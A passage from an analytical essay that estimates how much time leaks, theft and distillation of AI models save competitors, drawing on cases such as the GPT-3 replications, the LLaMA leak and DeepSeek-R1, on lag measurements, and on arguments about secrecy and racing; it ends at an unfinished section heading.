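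Outsiders can check little of this, because the accusers hold the logs. Even if the counts are right, they measure how much a company used a model, not how much its own model improved. If the average answer in Anthropic's February count had 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens of answers, roughly a thousandth of the text used to pretrain the first Apertus model. That would be far too little to replace pretraining, but it could be a lot for post-training, where a thousand good examples can sometimes teach a skill.

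Similar uncertainty surrounds Kimi K3. After US claims that Moonshot had built it through "IP theft", researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Both explanations could be true, since a developer can design a new architecture and still distill some abilities from another model.

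*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result.

Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% and blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The company can measure only the distillation campaigns it recognizes, so it may be overestimating how much it has stopped.

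### Thefts that nobody has noticed

The known cases are a biased sample. Outsiders learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the files publicly, and of the Claude Code release because anyone could download it. A competitor or intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to use it in secret.

Suppose some period had ten public leaks and fifty quiet thefts. If outsiders learned of every leak but only one theft in ten, they would count ten leaks and five thefts. Theft would seem to account for a third of the cases when it accounted for five-sixths. The true detection rate is unknown, so nobody can correct the count.

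Companies may also keep quiet about the thefts they do discover, as OpenAI did for more than a year. But they have an incentive to publicize distillation. Anthropic, for example, cites distillation campaigns as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports. It would not have that incentive to publicize a break-in caused by its own mistake. The public record may therefore overstate how common distillation is relative to theft.

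Some routes, such as software flaws and listening devices, can stay open for years. A 2017 RAND study found that, on average, 6.9 years passed between an attacker discovering an unknown software flaw and someone else disclosing it publicly. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a hidden microphone, which the Americans did not find until 1952.

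## How a leak shortens the time needed to copy a model

A competitor that obtains confidential information usually still has work to do before it has a comparable model, and how much depends on what leaked. If it has the weights, it needs only servers to run them, but if one of its engineers has only heard about a new optimizer, it may be many months from a finished model.

### Discovery, preparation and training

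Matching a model takes three kinds of work. In discovery, researchers find out what works, mostly by running experiments that fail. In preparation, engineers collect and filter data and write the training software. In training, the company obtains computing power and uses it to train the model. These can overlap, since a company can order chips while its researchers are still experimenting.

| What leaks | Discovery | Preparation | Training |
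|---|---|---|---|
| News that something works | Shorter | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the company may order chips sooner |
| The method | Mostly unnecessary | Slightly shorter | Shorter if the method saves computing power |
| The code | Mostly unnecessary once engineers understand the code | Much shorter, except for the data | Fewer failed runs |
| The weights | Unnecessary for this model | Unnecessary for this model | Unnecessary for this model |

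The news that an approach works can, alone, save a lot of time. A research manager who doesn't know whether an approach will work has to divide staff among several, but can put everyone on one after a rival has succeeded with it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models. But companies usually announce this kind of news themselves when they launch a product, so a leak brings it forward only by the time left until the launch. The rumors about Strawberry in August 2024, for example, came only weeks before OpenAI released it as o1.

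A record of failures also shortens discovery. A team that planned to test ten ideas one after another, for two weeks each, could save 14 weeks by learning that seven had already failed elsewhere.

### When a leak saves time

The time a leak saves depends on when the competitor would have had the insight anyway:

S = max(0, min(D, P, O) − (L + A))

S is the number of months saved, L is the date of the leak, and A is the time the competitor needs to absorb the insight by understanding it, testing it and building it into its own system. Without the leak, the competitor would have had the insight working by date D through its own discovery, by P through publication or by O through observing the product. Only the earliest of these dates matters. S is never less than zero, because a competitor can ignore a leak that comes too late.

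Suppose a lab discovers a form of attention that needs less compute, and a competitor would have developed it independently by month 6. In month 2, a researcher leaves the lab for the competitor and describes the method to new colleagues, who take one month to get it working. The leak saves the competitor three months. If the lab sells a model that uses the method, and the competitor could have worked it out from the model's response times and had it running by month 4, the leak saves only one month. A leak in month 5 would save nothing in either case.

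A leak is therefore less valuable if the lab plans to publish soon or to launch a product that reveals the idea, and the lab then has less reason to slow its researchers down with strict security. A competitor that is already close to the idea also gains less from a leak than one that would have taken years to find it.

Nobody knows in advance when a competitor would find an idea independently, and this uncertainty tends to raise the average time saved by a leak. In the example, suppose the competitor was equally likely to find the idea in month 2, 6 or 10. The average is still month 6, but the leak would save zero, three or seven months, an average of about 3.3. Real estimates are much less certain. Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have needed six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws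 behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

### Converting an insight into months of progress

The formula treats a trick that cuts training costs by a tenth the same as one that cuts them by three-quarters. To compare their sizes, one can ask how long ordinary progress would have taken to produce the same gain. If the computing power needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, then after t months a developer needs only 2^(−t/8) of the original amount. An insight that cuts the requirement by a factor k leaves 1/k of it. Setting the two equal gives

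M = 8 × log₂(k)

where M is the insight's worth in months of progress. A factor of two is worth eight months and a factor of four 16 months, while a saving of one-tenth is worth about five weeks.

The eight-month rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which measured it on models from 2012 to 2023. In the same study, Epoch AI estimates that the transformer contributed almost two years of progress, which is a factor of nearly eight by this formula. It estimates that DeepMind's revised scaling laws of 2022 contributed eight to 16 months, or a factor of two to four. But Epoch AI warns that its statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of a single innovation.

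A leaked insight worth 16 months of progress may save a competitor less than 16 months. If the competitor would have found it three months later anyway, the leak gives it a fourfold advantage in computing power for only those three months. After that, it keeps only what it gained in the meantime, such as a better model that it could sell sooner.

The conversion also ignores growth in computing power. RAND gives a growth rate of fifteenfold a year for effective compute, which combines better algorithms with larger training runs. At that rate, a developer would quadruple its effective compute in about six months. For a competitor that can buy enough chips to keep up that rate, the same insight would therefore save about six months rather than 16.

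Other estimates of the halving time vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price customers pay for a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, it looks only at open models, where competition should affect prices less, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a factor of about three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with Epoch's and with a 2025 guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three nearly agree, though Epoch's figure concerns the cost of training models and that of *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running them.

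*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a much faster rate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level. The compute falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 60 on a weighted average.

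| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power or cost | Halving time | Worth of a fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 3 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| Amodei's guess | About 4 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.9 months | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | 4 months |

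An insight saves fewer months when the field moves faster, because ordinary progress would soon have produced the same gain. MIRI forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Over that range, a fourfold saving could equal between three months and two years of progress.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that the 60× estimate depended on a few wasteful models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that their developers had used enormous computing power to make up for weak methods, which made the next models to match them look very efficient. Without these wasteful models, the reader expected the rate to be close to older estimates. The faster rate may still apply to a company copying one of them, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve.

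The factor k can also differ between the company an insight leaks from and the one that obtains it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with assumed numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. At the eight-month rate, the same leak would save a small developer about one month and a large one 16 months.

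Leaks about data may help a competitor more than leaks about architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and open training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests that a competitor could use a stolen filtering method without stealing the recipe it was designed for.

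But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a leading model takes, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. The conversion doesn't account for this, because it measures only how much less compute a result needs, and a competitor without those fixes might not get the result with any amount of compute.

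### How faster pretraining may have changed the conversion

The eight-month rate predates the recent acceleration at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the loss figures Pachocki published for 13 models. The later line is 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one, even though they left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Under scaling laws, a company that multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year and changes nothing else would instead see its loss fall by less each year.

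If better algorithms caused all of the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's chart, and the halving time had been eight months until then, it would now be about 1.1 months, and a fourfold saving would be worth little more than two months. If larger training runs caused all of it, the saving would still be worth 16 months. OpenAI's chart does not separate the two causes. The sevenfold figure also compares OpenAI with its own slow years, while Epoch's eight-month rate describes many developers over a decade, so the 1.1-month figure is an extreme case rather than an estimate.

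In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered a less dramatic explanation for the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The jump might therefore combine a backlog of ordinary improvements with a delayed increase in computing power. gw did not claim to know this, but thought it should be the default explanation unless another proved better. If it is right, the best guide is the average over the whole record, which by a rough calculation is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

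Measurement problems may also explain some of the bend. Mowshowitz notes that the test text is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some of the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

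Evidence from Anthropic suggests a smaller speedup that covers more than pretraining. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, though she had not seen the redacted evidence. If algorithms now improve twice as fast as they did in Epoch's data, the halving time is four months and a fourfold saving equals eight months of progress.

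AI agents that do research would also change the dates in the time-saved formula. Suppose the competitor in the attention example had agents that doubled the speed of its research. It would find the idea on its own by month 3 instead of month 6, and could absorb a leak in half a month. A leak in month 2 would save it half a month instead of three months. But if only the leading lab had such agents, it would produce new insights faster while the competitor still needed as long to find each one, so the competitor would gain more from a steady supply of leaks.

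### Computing power, know-how and wrong leads

A leak may save no time if the competitor is waiting for chips. Suppose a company needs six months to discover a method, three to prepare and four to train the model, and its chips arrive in month 10. It would finish in month 14. If it learned the method from a leak at the start and absorbed it in a month, it would be ready to train in month 4, but it would still have to wait for the chips and finish in month 14.

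If the leaked method instead cuts the computing power needed by a factor of four, and the company already has a quarter of the chips, it could start in month 4 and finish in month 8, six months early. Companies short of chips therefore have the most to gain from insights that save computing power, and may gain nothing from other insights.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that AI labor has roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting a shortage of computing power, but thinks a shortage could still come later. In a shortage, a leaked result would save a competitor computing power as well as time, because the competitor could skip the experiments that produced it.

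A leaked method takes longer to use when some of the know-how was never written down. In the attention example, if the new colleagues had only a stolen document and needed four months instead of one to get the method working, they would have it in month 6, when they would have found it on their own. A company that hires the researcher can ask them what the document leaves out.

A leak can also be wrong. The 2023 rumors about GPT-4 disagreed on whether it had eight networks or sixteen. Even a correct number may not suit another system, as the Apertus team's learning rate did not suit its smaller model. Suppose a leak has a 60% chance of being right, and that using it saves three months if it is right and wastes one month of testing if it is wrong. It would save 1.4 months on average. If the chance were below 25%, the competitor would do better to ignore it.

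### Forecasts of what stolen insights are worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND write that theft could compress years of AI progress, but they deliberately did not estimate the effect of any particular theft. The most detailed public forecast is Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about how AI might develop. *Security Forecast* assumes that Chinese developers stay about six months behind the leading American company's internal models until early 2027, when China steals the weights of the company's best model and greatly narrows the gap. It gives no figure in months for stolen insights, but its assumptions imply a limit.

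China might otherwise reach each insight six months after the American company. If a spy passed on each secret when it was two weeks old, and China took a month to absorb it, the theft would save at most four and a half months. Ten such thefts would still save at most four and a half months overall, not 45, because the delays run at the same time. China would benefit only if it had the chips to use the insights.

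The constant six-month gap is hard to reconcile with Dean's view of security. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal important insights, and that about 1,000 employees had broad access to them. The forecast starts by assuming that 0.5% of these employees, or five people, are passing on secrets, roughly the Manhattan Project's rate. With so many ways to steal, insights should have been reaching China all along. Either the six-month figure already accounts for these leaks, or something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps China from catching up. Better security would widen the gap in the first case but would do little in the second.

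By Dean's standard, a company reaches a given security level if it can probably stop the corresponding attacker from stealing more than one kilobyte of its ten most useful kilobytes of secrets from the past month. A kilobyte is about 170 English words, which is enough for the attention formula but far too little for a training pipeline. A company could therefore meet the standard and still lose its best idea. Dean also says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but Dean's figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. Correcting the error strengthens Dean's argument that limits on data transfers help to protect weights but do almost nothing to protect insights.

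Stolen weights could also shorten discovery in a way the three-part breakdown omits. Dean expects the best models to speed up AI research itself, so that a lead grows over time. If he is right, a thief could use the stolen model for research as well as a product, and so reach later insights sooner, provided the thief had enough chips to run many copies at once.

RAND's estimate of "years" could be right for a competitor that is years behind and would otherwise have taken that long to reach the stolen insights. Such a competitor is also the least likely to have the chips and engineers needed to use those insights.

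## What dated cases show about copying times

Estimates of how much time a leak saves a competitor depend on guesses about when the competitor would have succeeded without it. The dates on which developers caught up with several well-known models are public, which allows a rough check of these estimates. In most of these cases, publications and product launches seem to have saved competitors more time than leaks did.

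### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights. In 2022 Ben Cottier, then a fellow at Rethink Priorities, studied how quickly other developers caught up. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts.

Seven months after GPT-3 was published, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first successful replication of GPT-3 came after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B. It has as many weights as GPT-3 and was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks.

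Neither figure measures how long the copying took. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but announced it a year later, so outsiders would have put the gap at 19 months. Cottier estimated that Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that Meta published about four months after training ended. By that estimate, about 16 of the 23 months had passed before Meta started.

| Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
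|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Its chips were up to six times as efficient, which could account for most of the difference. A competitor that waits two years can therefore copy a model much more cheaply even if nothing leaks.

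A lack of computing power held developers back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Cottier estimated that a project of this kind spent, on average, 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. A team also needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3, could not get enough chips and ended up with a model of 20 billion weights.

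Cottier also estimated how much time these groups saved by having particular information, or lost by lacking it. Copying GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI had published, saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of good public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks. EleutherAI lost about another four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one.

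A leak of OpenAI's code could have saved a small group roughly two months and a large company with experienced engineers roughly two weeks. But even with the code and the data, EleutherAI would have been short of chips.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, but they didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably models improve with size. Cottier therefore thought publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up copying. Without OpenAI's papers, he expected a delay of six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. He based this estimate partly on trends in computing power and partly on interviews, and warned that many of his conclusions had little hard evidence behind them.

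Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study because neither seemed to have mattered. He had not come across any cases, and two people who worked on security at Anthropic could not think of a real model theft either. This is weak evidence that there were none, since a successful thief would have kept quiet. The study shows that developers could catch up with GPT-3 without any known leak, but not how much faster they would have been with one.

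### What OpenAI and DeepMind gained by waiting

Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

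His six-month figure allows a rough estimate of the effect of a longer wait. If OpenAI had held back its papers and all news of GPT-3 for three more months, Google and DeepMind might have lost about three months. A year's wait would probably have set them back only about six months, because someone else would have made the discovery in the meantime. At the low end of the interval, waiting more than a month would have gained OpenAI nothing further.

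DeepMind's wait was longer, but each month of it probably had less effect. In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced a model comparable to GPT-3, and several others followed before the Gopher paper appeared that December. By then every large developer knew that such models worked, so DeepMind was mainly withholding details of how it had trained its own.

### What people built after the LLaMA leak

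Meta's LLaMA models became available to anyone on March 3, 2023, when somebody posted a link to the weights, which Meta had been sharing with researchers. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) contains a Google strategy memo, leaked two months later, with a timeline of the weeks after the link was posted. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison recorded some of the first projects as they happened.

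| Date in 2023 | Project | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | The smallest LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, at ten seconds per token | Not reported |
| March 12 | Dalai, a simple installer for running LLaMA at home | Not reported |
| March 13 | Alpaca, a Stanford model that follows instructions | Under $600 |
| March 25 | GPT4All, a model and a collection of others | $100 |
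| March 28 | LLaMA-Adapter, which can also interpret images | One hour of training |
| March 30 | Vicuna, trained on conversations with ChatGPT | $300 |
| April 3 | Koala, a chat model from Berkeley | $100 |
| April 15 | Open Assistant, with a public dataset for training on human feedback | Not reported |

Some of the memo's dates are unreliable. It dates Vicuna to March 19, but the announcement it links to is from March 30. It also dates llama.cpp, the first practical way to run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, to March 18, but Willison had recorded people using it on the much weaker Raspberry Pi a week earlier.

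These projects were cheap because Meta had already paid for pretraining, the expensive part. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes spending less than $500 on 52,000 example instructions and answers from an OpenAI model, then less than $100 on three hours of training with eight chips. That training took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had reported 82,432 for pretraining the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model that Alpaca was built on, about 3,400 times as many.

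The results were good for the price but hard to measure. In a blind comparison, five of the students who made Alpaca preferred its answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. They acknowledged that the test was small and that Alpaca made things up more often. Willison reproduces a chart from the memo in which GPT-4 graded the 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76% and Vicuna at 92%, with ChatGPT set at 100%. The memo calls this grading method suspect.

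Some of this work could have been done without the leak. Meta was already giving researchers access to the weights, and university teams made Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. Taori and colleagues, who built Alpaca in March 2023, do not say how they got the weights, but they thanked Meta, followed its ban on commercial use and asked it for guidance before releasing their own model's weights. They probably could have built Alpaca without the leak.

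The leak mattered more to people whom Meta would probably have turned down. Programmers without academic posts could now use LLaMA, and they did much of the early work on running it on laptops and phones. The leak also gave university projects a much larger audience, since home users needed the original weights to try a modified LLaMA.

The leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality about three months early, or perhaps a little more if the excitement over LLaMA encouraged later releases. According to Epoch AI's list of models, an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, a roughly comparable model that anyone could download, on May 25. A group at Berkeley followed Meta's published description and finished its own 7-billion-weight version, OpenLLaMA, in June. Meta released Llama 2 in July.

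The leak saved frontier labs very little work, because Google and OpenAI already had stronger models and Meta had published LLaMA's design. The memo's author urged Google to learn from the techniques that outsiders had developed and published for adapting models cheaply. The author thought Meta had gained most, because these outsiders were improving its architecture for free.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

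The press leaks about OpenAI's reasoning models concerned a project that competitors badly wanted to copy. Since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch AI capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

| Date | Event | What competitors could learn |
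|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has a project called Q* | It solved grade-school math problems, which impressed some staff |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a new form of reinforcement learning for mathematics | The full method |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports on the same work under the name Strawberry | It used a special form of post-training, similar to a published Stanford method |
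| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini | Long reasoning worked, and reinforcement learning had produced it |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model | Its abilities, but not yet its weights |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | The weights and a detailed account of the training |

Competitors could learn from the 2023 report that OpenAI was excited about something to do with mathematics, but not how it worked. Many outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with A*, a search algorithm. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that it had tried a form of tree search and a second model that scored each step of the reasoning, and that neither worked well enough. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether rumors influenced those experiments. If they did, the leak may have delayed DeepSeek.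 The July report was more useful because it pointed to a particular published method, but it came only two months before the launch.

OpenAI revealed much more when it released o1-preview. It said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but it published a few complete examples.

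DeepSeek had already developed an important part of its own method. In the technique it published in February 2024, called group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all the answers to that problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, but this one uses the group's average reward instead.

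DeepSeek also started from a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the cost of V3. The main runs took less than two weeks on 512 chips. Computing power was therefore much less of an obstacle for a company with a good base model than it had been for the groups copying GPT-3.

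The length of the gap depends on which releases are compared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score, which matches the time between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek's preview came 69 days after o1-preview. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about level with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had made available to developers on December 17, 34 days before R1's release.

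In the ten months between the first Q* report and o1-preview, no competitor released a comparable reasoning model. In the 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all released one. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, and its developers had also decided against tree search and step-by-step scoring. This pattern suggests that most of these companies were responding to the product rather than the leaks, though better base models may also have helped.

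The press leaks may still have persuaded some companies to start sooner, and researchers may have passed on details privately. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which DeepSeek denied. But Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek did much of the work itself.

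### How far the followers trail in 2026

Several groups now regularly measure how far open-weight and Chinese models lag behind the leaders. Most look up when a closed or American model first reached the follower's current score. Their estimates range from about two to eight months.

| Estimate | Follower and comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by December 3 |
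| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, against closed models | 175 days when its weights came out |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models against closed models | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against American models | About 6 months |
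| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models against American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index on many random resamplings of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. This test is generous, since an open model that came out behind in 94 of 100 resamplings would still count as level. When Epoch AI requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

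The size of the gap also points to a longer lag. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If the leading score rises by 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the interval is six to just over nine months.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from the design of school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

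p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success on any given task. If GPT-5.5 solved a task 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 22% of the time.

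The estimated lag depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which include some that developers cannot see in advance, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so public tests can make a lag look shorter than it is. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more convincing.

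Lags also vary by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, but matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

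It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, a small change for such a noisy measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of benchmarks cannot fairly compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects when it was made. The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in 29 days because no better open model came out.

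All these estimates compare models that companies have released or let others test. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the estimates indicate. Followers may also hold models back, but a company that is behind usually has more reason to release quickly.

### Why a short lag does not prove leaking

Some followers now trail the leader by less than six months. If they could learn only from published papers, a six-month embargo on the leader's best methods should keep them at least that far behind on anything that depended on those methods, so they probably have faster ways to learn. They may learn from leaks, but they can also study the leader's products, train on its outputs or find the same methods themselves. DeepSeek's work on R1 shows how much a well-prepared company can do on its own.

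Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain follower relies on leaks, and that a copying lag under four months has a 60% chance of occurring with leaks and a 45% chance without them. Seeing such a lag should raise the observer's estimate only to about 36%, because a short lag is only somewhat more likely if the follower relies on leaks.

Comparing countries also does not suggest that leaks determine the lag. If ideas spread mainly through conversations and job changes, American companies should benefit most, because their staff live near those of the frontier labs and often move between employers. Yet Amazon's model was 175 days behind at release, while the model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, was 64 days behind. This is a weak test, because Amazon may have put less effort into open-weight models and American companies may keep their best models closed.

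A long lag doesn't rule out leaks, because a follower might know a leader's methods and still spend a year waiting for chips. This happened to the groups copying GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published much of what they needed.

Better evidence would be a detail that the follower was unlikely to have found in any other way, such as an unpublished setting with no obvious advantage over the alternatives, or a copied mistake, like the shared bugs in the Autodesk case. Outsiders can rarely check closed models for such details. They have a better chance with open-weight models, whose architecture anyone can inspect, but they would still lack most of the training settings.

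## What secrecy costs and what it protects

In the cases with known dates, other developers took between a few months and about two years to catch up, mostly without any known leak. Secrecy therefore mainly delays competitors. Companies have commercial reasons to want that delay, but some researchers argue that it can also benefit the public. It postpones misuse, and it may let the leading developer work on safety without a competitor close behind.

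### The argument from competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because a developer can share any of these without the others. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he was more worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Shared code and science would bring competitors closer together, and a developer whose rivals were a month behind could not use a safety method that took six months or made its model perform worse without losing its lead.

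Openness about safety techniques and goals largely avoids this problem, and Bostrom thought it was probably good in the long run. He also recognized that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolize the technology.

Bostrom had earlier worked on a mathematical version of the argument with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, called *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins the race. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

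s = min(1, Δ / e)

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, on a scale where complete safety takes away 1 unit of capability. The enmity e runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, if it minds that as much as a disaster. If the leader chose more safety than this level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

With an advantage of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If publication halves the advantage, the safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Halving the enmity as well would return the chance of disaster to 50%, so better relations between developers could improve safety as much as secrecy does.

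The leader in this model uses its whole advantage for safety, because a disaster would hurt it too. A real company could use the time to launch more products instead. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, which is a reason not to publish figures such as OpenAI's loss curve. But OpenAI's chief scientist published that curve partly to help developers agree on limits, which the teams in the model cannot do.

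### GPT-2 and the argument from misuse

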